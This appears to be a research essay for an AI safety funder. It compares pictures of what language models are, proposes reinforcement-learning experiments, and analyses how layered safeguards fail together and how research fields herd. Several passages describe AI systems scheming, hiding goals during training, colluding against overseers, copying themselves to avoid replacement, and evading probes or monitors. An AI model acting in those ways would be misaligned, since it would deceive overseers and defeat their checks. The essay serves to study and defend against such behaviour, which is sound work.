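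Defenders of each picture should give probabilities rather than a plain yes or no. If three results are possible, a cautious defender who gives each a third can never be badly wrong. But if a rival gave 70% to the result that occurs, credence in the cautious defender's picture falls by a factor of 2.1 relative to the rival's. Defenders should also make their own predictions, because when critics work out what a picture implies, as with the base model's place in the comparison of characters, its defenders can reply that they never believed it.

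The behaviour that researchers measure should also resemble the behaviour that worries the funder. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests in which researchers describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. They might ask, for example, whether the model would secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced. An agent in that position would have to work out from a mass of emails, chat messages and files that someone plans to replace it. It could take any action its tools allowed, and would then have to deal with the consequences. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the assumption that a model's answers show how an agent built on it would behave "Scaffold-generalization", after the software that connects the model to its tools. They say that whether the assumption holds is an open empirical question.

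Isolde's interviews give reason to take the criticism seriously. Tests of emergent misalignment based only on conversation have the same limitation, since a model may say it wants to take over the world without trying to. A funder should give more weight to results from agents that can act in a simulated company or computer system, although these tests are more expensive and require more capable models.

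### Varying the amount of reinforcement learning

The persona and agent pictures differ mainly in what they claim reinforcement learning does to a network, but few experiments vary how much of it a network receives. The closest evidence comes from OLMo-3, a model whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. G. and Lindsey tested whether each copy was more confident in its own text than in other models' text. The base model was not. After training on example conversations, the model was more confident in its own text only when that text appeared in the Assistant's turn. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, it was more confident in its own text wherever the text appeared, and reinforcement learning on checked answers widened the gap somewhat.

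The first two kinds of training used text that the model had not written, so reinforcement learning is apparently not necessary for a model to recognise its own text. This is mild evidence against the view that every sign of a self depends on reinforcement learning. But the stages differed in their data and methods, and each built on the one before, so comparing them cannot show the effect of more of the same training.

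A better design would vary the amount of reinforcement learning. The experimenters would start with one base model and give every copy the same assistant training, including documents in which the Assistant has a trait that will sometimes lower its reward, such as always admitting when it has failed to solve a problem. They would then give the copies 0, 1, 4 or 16 units of reinforcement learning that rewards only results. The copies with less reinforcement learning would need extra training on ordinary conversations to keep the total amount of training equal, so that the experimenters could distinguish the effect of reward from simple forgetting.

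Half the copies should train on tasks a person could do in writing, and half on tasks that no character in the training text performs. Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant's character to be a better guide on the first kind of task, so the split would test their explanation as well as their conclusion. With three repeats to allow for chance differences between training runs, the experiment needs 24 copies.

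These predictions are invented to show how much we could learn from such an experiment, and the defenders would have to supply their own. The starting credences are 50% for persona, 30% for agent and 20% for pattern-matching, and later credences are listed in the same order.

| Result | Probability under persona | Under agent | Under pattern-matching | Credences afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
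| The trait survives every dose | 70% | 20% | 10% | 81%, 14%, 5% |
| The trait fades as the dose rises | 20% | 70% | 10% | 30%, 64%, 6% |
| At every dose, the trait appears only in prompts that resemble the documents | 10% | 10% | 80% | 21%, 13%, 67% |

With the payoffs from the earlier example and constant returns, the best line of work to fund would be different for each result, though in the third case it would be best only by a narrow margin.

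The second result would need a follow-up, because the trait could fade for two reasons. The network might have acquired a goal outside the character, or, as Kokotajlo expects, training might have distorted the Assistant itself. A modified coin-flip test could help distinguish them. The experimenters would pair a task that training rewarded heavily, but the Assistant says it dislikes, with one it says it likes. If the coin in the user's text favours the task the Assistant says it likes, its preferences have probably leaked into the text. If the coin favours the rewarded task, something other than the Assistant's stated preferences is affecting the text. An Assistant that misreports what it likes could produce the same result, so the experimenters would have to check whether its choices as an agent agree with what it says.

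Very small models may be unsuitable for these experiments, although 24 copies of a large one would be expensive. G. and Lindsey found almost no sign that models of about two billion parameters recognise their own text, while the effect was largest at about 70 billion. If goals outside the character also appear only in larger networks, experiments on small models would miss them. The results would then seem to support the persona picture, even though the experiments had little chance of producing evidence against it.

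## Safeguards that fail together because they share an assumption

Developers release models before anyone has settled which picture of them is right. They usually rely on several safeguards, so that if one fails, another may still work. The funder's table does not capture this because it adds up the payoffs of different lines of work. When two safeguards protect the same model, the second helps only in cases the first misses, so its value depends on whether they tend to fail in the same cases.

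### Defence in depth

Engineers use the term "defence in depth" for protecting a system with several layers of safeguards. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes five levels for a power plant. Careful design and construction prevent faults. Control systems correct abnormal operation, safety systems handle the accidents that designers planned for, and staff try to limit worse ones. If radioactive material escapes, an emergency response outside the plant reduces the harm. The advisory group calls the independence of the levels a key element, because a failure at one level should not weaken the next.

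A common-cause failure occurs when one event or mistake disables several protections at once. A fire can start an accident and also destroy the equipment for dealing with it, so engineers keep duplicate safety systems physically apart. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) gives a similar warning about small modular reactors, several of which may share a site and a control room. If planners assume that only one reactor can fail, they will be unprepared for a flood that disables several.

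Safeguards for a language model may use quite different methods but all depend on the same assumption about what the model is, for example that a character drives its behaviour. If that assumption is wrong, they can all fail together.

### How a shared assumption changes the arithmetic

Suppose a developer has five safeguards, and each fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, all five fail together with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the picture behind all five is wrong, in which case they all fail. Each safeguard can still fail 20% of the time overall, provided it fails one time in nine when the picture is right, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The probability that all five fail is then

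0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵ ≈ 0.100015,

or about 10%, which is more than 300 times as high. The failure rate of each safeguard is the same in both cases, so a developer who knows only those rates cannot tell which case she is in.

Two of these safeguards have a joint failure rate of 11.1%, and three have a rate of 10.1%. Adding more safeguards that depend on the same assumption can't bring the rate below 10%. But adding a sixth safeguard that doesn't depend on it would halve the rate to 5%, even if that safeguard failed half the time. Making the original five twice as reliable when the assumption is right would hardly change the rate.

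The 10% is a credence about a fact that stays the same from one action to the next, not the share of harmful actions that get through. If the picture is right about this model, almost none get through, and if it is wrong, they all do. If the developer tests her safeguards only on models for which the picture is right, she will see each safeguard fail about 11% of the time, and the failures will look independent. Her results won't show that the safeguards all fail together when the picture is wrong.

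Safeguards can also fail together without sharing a false assumption, because some cases are hard for all of them. Eckhardt and Lee's work on software reliability, cited in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), showed that differences in difficulty are enough to make separately developed programs fail together. Suppose each of five safeguards misses 5% of ordinary attacks and 80% of difficult ones, and a fifth of attacks are difficult. Each safeguard again misses 20% overall, but 6.6% of attacks get past all five. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, and attributes 71% of the association between failures to how hard each behaviour was to elicit from the undefended model.

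Using models from different developers may not remove the problem either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

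### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how far techniques for aligning AI share weaknesses. They compared seven:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the answers that human raters prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) has an AI judge the answers by a set of written principles.
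- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it will do better than its teacher.
- Debate has two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and rewards the winner.
- Iterated amplification has a person break a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, trains those systems on the combined result, and repeats the process.
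- Representation engineering finds patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals.

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety, and they consider seven. Developers may be unwilling or unable to accept a technique's drawbacks, including any loss of performance. Capabilities may reach an extreme level or jump suddenly. A model may start pretending to be aligned early in its training. AI systems may collude against their human overseers. Emergent misalignment may occur. Judging work may not be much easier than doing it, which would undermine training based on feedback. A model may also generalise from its alignment training in a dangerous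 way, for instance by behaving well only in situations like those it was trained on.

Their table shows which techniques they consider vulnerable to each condition:

| Technique | Cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging is hard | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
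| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

These entries are Dung and Mai's judgements, based on how each technique works and on published research. They did not measure how often the techniques fail together, and they call the analysis highly exploratory. For example, they consider RLHF safe from collusion because all its feedback comes from people, so there is no second AI for the model to collude with. They think representation engineering could protect against emergent misalignment because researchers have linked that behaviour to internal features for bad characters. But developers apply it after the model has gained its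 abilities, so a model that was already deceptive might evade it.

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six vulnerabilities, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. Dung and Mai say the three overlap because they all build on the usual sequence of pre-training and post-training and depend on feedback. Building on that sequence also makes them cheap to adopt, so a company looking for the least expensive additional safeguard is likely to choose one with the same weaknesses as those it already has.

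Dung and Mai conclude that Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes. The case for iterated amplification is weaker than their table suggests, because they write in the text that it may be prone to both deception and collusion. That would give it four failure modes, twice as many as representation engineering. They also count capability growth as a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text, but mark it "unclear" in the table.

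They also recommend combining debate with representation engineering. According to the table, at least one of the two holds up under every condition except bad generalisation. But the table lists each condition separately, and some could easily occur together. A network with goals of its own might be deceptive from early in training, and two copies of it might collude in a debate. Representation engineering would then be vulnerable to the deception and debate to the collusion. Debate's good rating for early deception also assumes that the debate works as intended, which nobody has shown for a state-of-the-art general system.

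They therefore want public money for Scientist AI and iterated amplification, because private companies are unlikely to accept the loss of performance. Of the two, they consider Scientist AI more tractable. They want frontier laboratories to find out whether debate can be added to current training and combined with representation engineering. They also want more work on how models generalise from alignment training, since only Scientist AI avoids the problem of unpredictable generalisation. They argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

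That advice fits the arithmetic, but developers cannot combine every technique with every other. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering all fit current training. Scientist AI would need a new kind of training, and might replace the other techniques instead of adding a layer to them. Dung and Mai suggest that some methods could still be useful in reserve, in case current training starts to produce systems that resist shutdown.

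### Three safeguards that assume a character

Two of the seven failure modes are closely tied to particular pictures of what a language model is. Emergent misalignment is the one the persona picture explains best, and early deception is the one that people who hold the agent picture fear most. Researchers can therefore apply Dung and Mai's method to the pictures themselves.

A company might protect its assistant by including examples of well-behaved AI in the training text, using inoculation prompting, and probing for human traits such as deceit. If the persona picture is right, these safeguards complement one another, because the examples and inoculation shape the assistant's character and the probes check the result.

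If the network has goals of its own, better training examples may improve only the character it plays. A scheming network would hide its bad behavior during training, so developers would have nothing to inoculate against. Probes could detect honesty in the Assistant and miss the network's plan. The company might then treat the model's admirable character, clean training results and clean audit as three separate reasons for confidence, although all three depend on the assumption that the character determines the model's behavior.

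To see how much this matters, leave out the pattern-matching picture and give the persona picture a credence of 70% and the agent picture 30%. Suppose that each safeguard fails to stop a given disaster 20% of the time under the persona picture and 90% of the time under the agent picture, and that the failures are independent once we know which picture is right. These numbers are invented. Each safeguard then fails 41% of the time on average. Someone who multiplied the averages would put the chance of all three failing at about 7%, but the correct figure is

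0.7 × 0.2³ + 0.3 × 0.9³ ≈ 22%.

A fourth safeguard of the same kind would lower this only to 20%. A restriction on what the model can access would lower this to 11% if the restriction failed half the time under either picture, even though it is less reliable on average than any of the other three safeguards.

### Which safeguard would break the dependence

Limits on access are the obvious candidate for a safeguard that doesn't depend on an assumption about the Assistant's character, because a block on a bank account works the same way whatever leads the model to try to use the account. But the people and software that enforce the limit can reintroduce that assumption. An employee who approves payments after reading the Assistant's explanation of them is relying on the Assistant's honesty. She should check the payment itself, using a record that the model cannot edit.

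A second AI that monitors the first has a similar weakness. If the monitor is a copy of the same model, it may have the same hidden goals. A different developer's model is a better choice, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites findings that models' errors become more correlated as models grow more capable, and that a model judging other models favours those that resemble it. For some actions, the developer can instead use a fixed rule in ordinary software, which has no goals and cannot collude.

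The company's own decisions can also make the safeguards depend on one another. Good results from probes and character tests may persuade managers that the access limits are unnecessary and can be removed. If the agent picture is right, removing them would eliminate the only protection that works. The IAEA advisory group has a rule against this kind of reasoning: having several elements of defence does not justify continuing to run a plant without one of them. A developer could likewise refuse to relax a limit when the evidence for doing so assumes the persona picture.

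Sometimes no independent layer is available. Nuclear engineers have none against the sudden failure of a reactor's pressure vessel, so they make that failure less likely by choosing materials carefully, inspecting the vessel and adding safety margins. The closest equivalent for a developer is to avoid the kinds of training most likely to give a network goals of its own. If none of the developer's safeguards would stop such a network, making it less likely to arise may do more good than adding another layer of protection.

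### When failures are partial

In the worked examples, a false assumption disables every safeguard at once, which may exaggerate the danger. Safeguards that share an assumption may weaken by different amounts and at different times when it is false. Dung and Mai's definition of a failure mode requires only a non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques can share a failure mode and still rarely fail together.

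The case for spending more on an independent safeguard depends on how often the existing ones fail when their shared picture is wrong, as well as on how likely that picture is to be wrong. If the three character-based safeguards fail 50% of the time under the agent picture instead of 90%, the chance that all three fail drops from 22% to about 4%. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind would lower it further, to 2.0%, slightly better than the 2.2% that the access restriction would achieve.

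Safeguards that fail at different times can also help. The IAEA advisory group observes that in most severe accidents, staff have a substantial period to act before damage to the reactor core becomes unavoidable. Developers might have a similar period if heavy reinforcement learning gradually distorted an assistant's character. The benefit of good training examples might fade early, while probes could still detect familiar signs of deceit. Developers who ran the probes after each stage of training might notice the change in time to stop. A system that tries to get around its safeguards may also lack information about some of them, and an attempt to defeat one could trigger another.

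These points apply best to failures that nobody is planning, such as those caused by a distorted character or a bundle of bad habits. They are weakest against a schemer, which is also the kind of agent that would make the shared assumption most dangerous. A schemer could wait until it expected every safeguard to fail, so it would not matter that some had weakened earlier than others. Repeating the same probe also adds little protection if the probe measures the wrong thing, because every run will miss the plan for the same reason.

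A check that catches what the others miss also helps only if the company acts on it. Suppose three checks each have an independent 50% chance of detecting a hidden goal. If the company stops the model after any alarm, it misses the goal 12.5% of the time. If it waits for two alarms, it misses the goal 50% of the time, the same as with a single check. Requiring a second alarm reduces the risk of stopping the model by mistake, but it also lets the company dismiss a correct alarm because the other checks found nothing.

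## Why a research field converges on one picture

A developer who follows the research can end up with safeguards that all share an assumption. If most published work assumes that a character drives a model's behaviour, most of the available safeguards will assume it too. Economists and philosophers of science have described several ways in which people who each make a sensible choice can all end up on the same side of an open question.

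### Following earlier choices

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people deciding one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has some private evidence about whether it is worth adopting and can see what everyone before them chose, but not their reasons.

Suppose researchers choose one after another between the persona and agent pictures, and each sees the earlier choices. The two pictures are equally likely to be right, and each researcher's private evidence points to the right one 70% of the time. The first researcher follows her evidence, so the second can infer it from her choice. If his own evidence agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. If the first two choose the same picture, the third should choose it too, whatever her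 own evidence, because their choices together count for more. The fourth researcher then learns nothing new from her choice, so he should also follow the first two, and so should everyone after him. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade.

When the evidence is right 70% of the time, the first two researchers agree in 79% of cases. Otherwise their choices cancel out and the third starts afresh. If p is the probability that a person's evidence is right, the chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is

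(2 − p)(1 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²)),

which is 0.39/1.58, or about 25%, when p is 0.7. A thousand researchers who choose this way are right 75% of the time, hardly better than one researcher working alone. If just 25 of them had pooled their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been right 98% of the time.

A field does worse when the first researcher is slightly better informed than the second. If her evidence is right 71% of the time and his is slightly less reliable, he should defer to her even when his own evidence disagrees. Everyone else then follows, and the whole field is right 71% of the time. If her evidence is slightly less reliable than his, he will trust his own when they conflict, so later researchers can learn from two independent judgements. When those two agree, they are right about 84% of the time.

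Cascades break easily, because everyone knows they are based on little evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public finding weaker than one person's private evidence can be enough to make people use their own evidence again. In one of their examples, private evidence is right 75% of the time, and the group has settled on the right answer by the thousandth person in 81% of cases. With an average of one public finding per thousand people, this rises to 86%, and with an average of ten, to 98%.

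Agreement can also come from penalties for dissent or from the advantages of doing what others do, and these causes are harder to undo. A safety researcher who uses the same models, software and vocabulary as her colleagues can build on their code, and her reviewers will understand her paper. Unlike the evidence behind a cascade, these advantages grow as more people join.

Researchers know more about one another's reasons than the cascade model assumes. They publish papers, so later researchers can see much of the evidence itself, and enough contrary evidence can change the majority's choice. But researchers seldom publish their hunches or failed projects, and a list of new grants shows which proposals a funder liked but usually not how close the decision was.

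### Credit and the division of labour

Researchers who share all their evidence may still divide their work badly. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a day in 1787 when the evidence favoured the old phlogiston theory by 51 to 49 until noon and Lavoisier's new chemistry by 51 to 49 afterwards. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, the whole profession switches theories as soon as the news arrives. Anyone directing the profession would have wanted chemists working on both theories before and after noon.

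Kitcher points out that believing a theory differs from working on it, and that a community should care mainly about how it divides the work. Someone who wants only to hold true beliefs herself has little reason to work on the less likely theory unless other people are already working on the more likely one.

He illustrates this with chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that the images are more promising. If n people use method i, let its chance of success be pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)), where pᵢ is its chance with unlimited effort and k is how quickly it responds to more people. If at most one method can work, the best number to assign to the first, out of N people, is

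n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

With 100 researchers and invented values of 0.5 for p₁, 0.3 for p₂ and 0.1 for k, the best split is 53 to 47, which gives a 79% chance of success. If everyone uses the more promising method, the chance is 50%.

Ambition can solve much of this problem. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone who used the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. Some researchers will then choose the less promising method because fewer people would compete for the prize if it succeeded. With the same numbers, researchers settle into a split of about 63 to 37 between the methods, which also gives a 79% chance of success. Kitcher concludes that a community of people seeking fame can do better than one whose members each follow the evidence.

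Michael Strevens extended the idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Scientists give nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, however close the others were. He explains this rule as a way to divide resources between research programmes, and thinks it works well when a second success would add little to the first.

Safety research often doesn't meet that condition. Once one group has found the structure of a molecule, there is little value in another group finding it too. But if the first safeguard relies on a picture of language models that turns out to be false, a second one that doesn't rely on it may prevent a disaster. If people consider the problem solved after the first success, whoever builds the second safeguard gets too little credit.

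Credit also works badly when a method needs many people before it has much chance of success. Kitcher considers a case in which the chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. Suppose each of the two methods needs 30 people to reach its full chance of success, and all 100 researchers start on the first. Each researcher then has a 0.5% chance of winning the prize. Anyone who switched to the second method alone would have only about a 0.1% chance, so nobody switches. The community's chance of success stays at 50%, though a good split would raise it to 80%.

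Kitcher's remedy is for several people to switch together, as when the head of a laboratory moves her whole group. On these numbers, each member of a group of six would have a slightly better chance by switching than by staying, and others would then gain by joining them. Someone who wants safety researchers to take up a neglected picture may therefore have to recruit a group, because offering one person a grant would achieve little.

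### Disagreement that lasts long enough

A further difficulty, which the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied in 2007 and 2010, is that researchers may learn about a theory only while somebody is working on it. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model with doctors who can prescribe an old drug, known to work half the time, or a new one whose success rate they don't know. Each doctor prescribes the drug she thinks is better, then revises her opinion using her own results and those of the doctors she is in contact with. If they all come to prefer the old drug, they get no more evidence about the new one, so they never find out if the new one is better.

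In Zollman's simulations, the new drug worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%, so about 46% of batches of 1,000 patients would make the new drug look worse. If every doctor sees every result, one unlucky batch can lead them all to abandon the new drug. If the doctors form a ring and each hears only from her two neighbours, fewer of them see that result at first, and the others may keep testing. Zollman found that doctors in sparse networks took longer to agree but were more often right.

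His historical example is the stomach ulcer. In 1954, a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and reported that bacteria could not live in the human stomach, but he had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacteria well. Most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, a reasonable response to a large and apparently careful study. Some doctors continued to report successful treatment with antibiotics, but few took the idea seriously again until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall's work around 1980.

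Stubbornness can help as a sparse network does, because people with strong opinions keep testing a theory after a bad result. But when Zollman combined very strong opinions with a sparse network, many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. Disagreement is useful only if it lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends, a pattern Zollman called transient diversity.

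Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with groups of 4 to 100 researchers, larger and smaller batches of data, and success rates for the better option of up to 70%. Restricting communication helped only in a small part of this range, where there were few researchers, little data in each batch and almost no difference between the options. Elsewhere, it made learning slower and no more accurate. They therefore warn against applying the result to a real community without good reason to think it meets those conditions. Their findings also suggest that running larger studies, which are less likely to mislead everyone, would have fewer drawbacks than restricting communication.

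Temporary disagreement also helps in other models. *Better than Best* simulates people looking for good solutions to a complicated problem and copying those they see around them. Groups whose members copied a solution better than their own, but not necessarily the best, did better than groups whose members always copied the best one available. Always copying the best could leave a group stuck on a solution that was only fairly good.

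Safety research meets some of the conditions that make early agreement dangerous. Large training runs are expensive, so few groups can repeat an important experiment, and the field will learn little about goals outside the characters if nobody looks for them. However, a well-designed experiment might tell the pictures apart much more clearly than a trial of 1,000 patients can tell apart two nearly identical drugs. In that case, sharing the result quickly would do far more good than harm.

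### What counts of safety papers can show

All three mechanisms could operate in safety research, but that doesn't show that the field has converged. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It assigns each paper to the one category that fits it best.

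| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

The two largest of the eleven categories account for 50 of the 80 papers. The papers are about as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over only four categories, as measured by the sum of the squared shares, a standard measure of concentration. That is fairly concentrated, but a sensible division of effort would also be uneven.

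The count classifies papers by method, not by picture. A researcher can use interpretability to study the Assistant's traits or to search for goals that belong to no character. The human-feedback category includes both ordinary training on people's preferences and debate, which its proponents designed for systems whose work people cannot easily check. The categories for power-seeking, model organisms and the control of untrusted AIs seem closest to the agent picture's concerns, and together they contain only four papers. This is only weak evidence that the companies neglected that picture, because other categories may contain relevant work.

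Commercial incentives could also explain much of the pattern. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes an assistant more helpful, so a company has reason to study it whatever its researchers believe about language models. Delaney and colleagues considered how research in each category would affect a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation and the usefulness of its products. They expected little growth in companies' incentives to work on model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design, and suggested that outside funding might be necessary in those areas.

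The figures are now more than two years old and leave out unpublished work. They also exclude most work by universities and independent organisations, which were already exploring the two approaches on which the companies had published no papers. The count therefore covers only three companies' past publications and cannot show whether the whole field has since moved towards the persona picture.

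Sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding features inside a network, show how a popular method can lose support. Many interpretability researchers adopted them in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that the autoencoders had done worse than simple probes at recognising harmful intent in users' prompts, and that it would give research on them lower priority.

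This is roughly what one would expect if a cascade had made the method popular, since one team changed course after modest public evidence. But researchers who had adopted the method for good reasons should also have changed course after a disappointing test, so the episode doesn't show that they had been following one another. It is also weak evidence about their picture of language models, because a team can replace sparse autoencoders with probes and still look only for traits that human characters have.

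Measuring convergence would require classifying papers by their assumptions. Two readers could take a random sample of safety papers, without knowing who wrote them, and judge whether each result would still be useful if the network had goals outside its characters, or if it had no stable character at all. Repeating this for papers from different years would show whether the field was relying more on the same assumptions. The readers would often disagree, because many papers leave their assumptions unstated, but their rate of disagreement would also be useful to know.

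### Automated researchers

AI systems that do research could make it easier to explore an unpopular picture. In Kitcher's example, nobody wanted to be the only person working on the second method. If one researcher could direct 30 competent AI systems, she could test the method properly without persuading any colleagues to risk their careers. A funder could support work on several pictures at once and stop the less successful projects without putting anybody out of a job.

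Thirty copies of a model do not provide 30 independent opinions. Suppose each copy correctly judges which picture a set of results supports 70% of the time. If the copies made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 98% of the time. If they always agreed, it would be right 70% of the time. If they all made the same judgement in half of cases and independent judgements in the other half, it would be right 84% of the time.

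The evidence on shared mistakes comes mostly from tasks other than judging research ideas. In the programming study that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes, even models from different developers tended to fail the same tests. Shared mistakes might be more or less common when models decide which research idea deserves another month of work. Models that learned from the same papers could easily agree on which ideas are promising, particularly if most of those papers are based on the same picture of language models.

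Telling each copy to defend a different picture may not produce real differences in judgement. In *ANIMASK*, assigned personas seldom made a demonstrable difference to how forcefully characters acted. That study used fiction, so its finding may not carry over to research, but it is a reason to check whether a copy that says it believes in the agent picture also chooses different experiments.

Automated researchers may be biased when they study language models in ways they would not be when studying molecules. If a developer has trained an assistant to think of itself as a stable character, as Reflection did with Beam, the assistant may favour the persona picture because of that training. And if the agent picture is right, an automated researcher with goals of its own might have reason to steer work away from finding them. Particularly for research into whether models have such goals, the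 developer needs people to check which projects the researcher drops as well as the results it reports.

A laboratory could measure some of this convergence before relying on automated researchers. It could show several models and a group of people the designs of experiments with unpublished results, and ask them to predict those results. If the models make the same mistakes much more often than the people do, the laboratory should treat the models as only a few independent opinions, however many copies it runs. Keeping people with different training on the project would then be more useful than adding copies.

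### When agreement reflects good evidence

A field can converge because one answer is right. Researchers who revive a failed idea, such as phlogiston in chemistry, use money and time that others could have spent better. Supporters of the persona picture can point to experiments whose results it explains well. If researchers adopted the picture for that reason, setting aside money for its rivals could mean paying people to ignore that evidence.

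Kitcher gives a condition for when dividing the work between two rival theories is worthwhile. Let q₁ be the probability that the favoured theory is true and q₂ the probability that its rival is. If everyone works on the same theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If people work on both and the true one overcomes its problems, which happens with probability r, the community gains a smaller amount, u₂. With enough people for both theories, dividing the work is better when

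r · u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) · u₁.

Suppose r is 0.8 and u₂ is half of u₁. The left side is then 0.4 times u₁, so the community should divide its work unless the favoured theory is more than 70% likely. If dangerous systems will arrive soon and delay does serious harm, u₂ might be only a quarter of u₁. The community should then concentrate its work on the favoured theory once it is more than 60% likely. Urgency can therefore justify convergence despite considerable doubt.

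The condition assumes that a false theory never overcomes its problems. That is optimistic for pictures of language models, since supporters of each one have explained most results after seeing them. Dividing the work may therefore produce no clear winner, which makes it less valuable. But safeguards designed for a rival picture may still offer protection, a benefit not included in Kitcher's example.

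How much a funder should learn from a consensus depends on how it formed. Without the pattern-matching picture, her credences of 50% in the persona picture and 30% in the agent picture become 62.5% and 37.5%. If one independent researcher who is right 70% of the time favours the persona picture, her credence in it should rise to about 80%. If a thousand such researchers favour it because of a cascade, her credence should rise only to about 84%. If the thousand had judged independently, near-unanimity would leave her with almost no doubt.

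She can ask researchers what convinced them, to see whether they reached the picture independently. If most name the same two or three papers, the field has less evidence than its size suggests. She can also check whether support grew after new results appeared or only after well-known groups adopted the picture. Neither sign is conclusive, because a few excellent papers may deserve to convince everybody, and a well-known group may have good private evidence.

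A better check uses people who don't know what the field believes. She could give statisticians or psychologists the designs and raw results of some experiments, without the published interpretations, and ask them to predict the results of other experiments. If they predict best when they reason in terms of characters, the persona picture has support that doesn't depend on its popularity.

She should also ask how hard researchers have looked for evidence against the consensus. They had good reason to abandon the strict form of the pattern-matching picture after it failed tests that could have supported it. A consensus favoring the persona picture over the agent picture would go beyond the published evidence, since few experiments have varied the amount of reinforcement learning.

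### Remedies for herding

Cascades and Zollman's networks seem to need opposite remedies. In a cascade, researchers have private evidence whatever they choose to work on, and the field goes wrong because they don't share it. In Zollman's model, there is evidence about an option only if somebody works on it, and sharing everything can lead people to drop the option too soon. Safety research has both problems, which a field can deal with by sharing evidence freely while paying some people to continue work that the evidence makes less attractive.

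**Reserved funding** does the second of these directly. A funder could set aside part of her budget for work that assumes a neglected picture and let that picture's proponents compete for the money. The reserve has to be large enough to support a working group, for the reason given in Kitcher's example. The funder should also set an end date or specify a result that would end the reserve. Otherwise it will keep disagreement going after the question is settled. Researchers who accept these grants risk spending years on an idea that fails, so the grants may need to last longer or pay better than usual.

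It is hard to decide which neglected pictures qualify, because almost any discredited idea is neglected. Funders could reasonably require applicants to name an experiment for which their picture and the popular one predict different results, and to say in advance which results would count against their own. Some applicants will describe ordinary work in unfamiliar terms to get the money. Reviewers who hold the neglected picture will be better at spotting this, but they will also have friends among the applicants, which could bias them.

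**Published credences** address the first problem. Once a year, researchers could report how probable they think each picture is and what evidence they have seen that others may not have. This separates what they believe from what they work on, which may depend on their skills or the jobs available. For example, a researcher may study the Assistant's character because her employer has the right equipment, but think the agent picture is more likely, and her published work would not reveal this.

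The answers help only if they are fairly independent. Researchers should submit them before seeing anyone else's, and the organisers should release them all at once. Anonymity would make it harder to copy a well-known researcher, but also harder to judge how much weight to give each answer. Even then, many answers will reflect earlier conversations with colleagues, so a funder who treats 500 responses as 500 separate pieces of evidence will be overconfident.

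Grant panels can use a simpler version. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that a group may do better when its best-informed members decide last, because the others then reveal what they know before they have an expert to follow. A panel could have its members write down their scores before meeting and let the most junior speak first. This takes little effort, so it is worth trying even if the effect is small.

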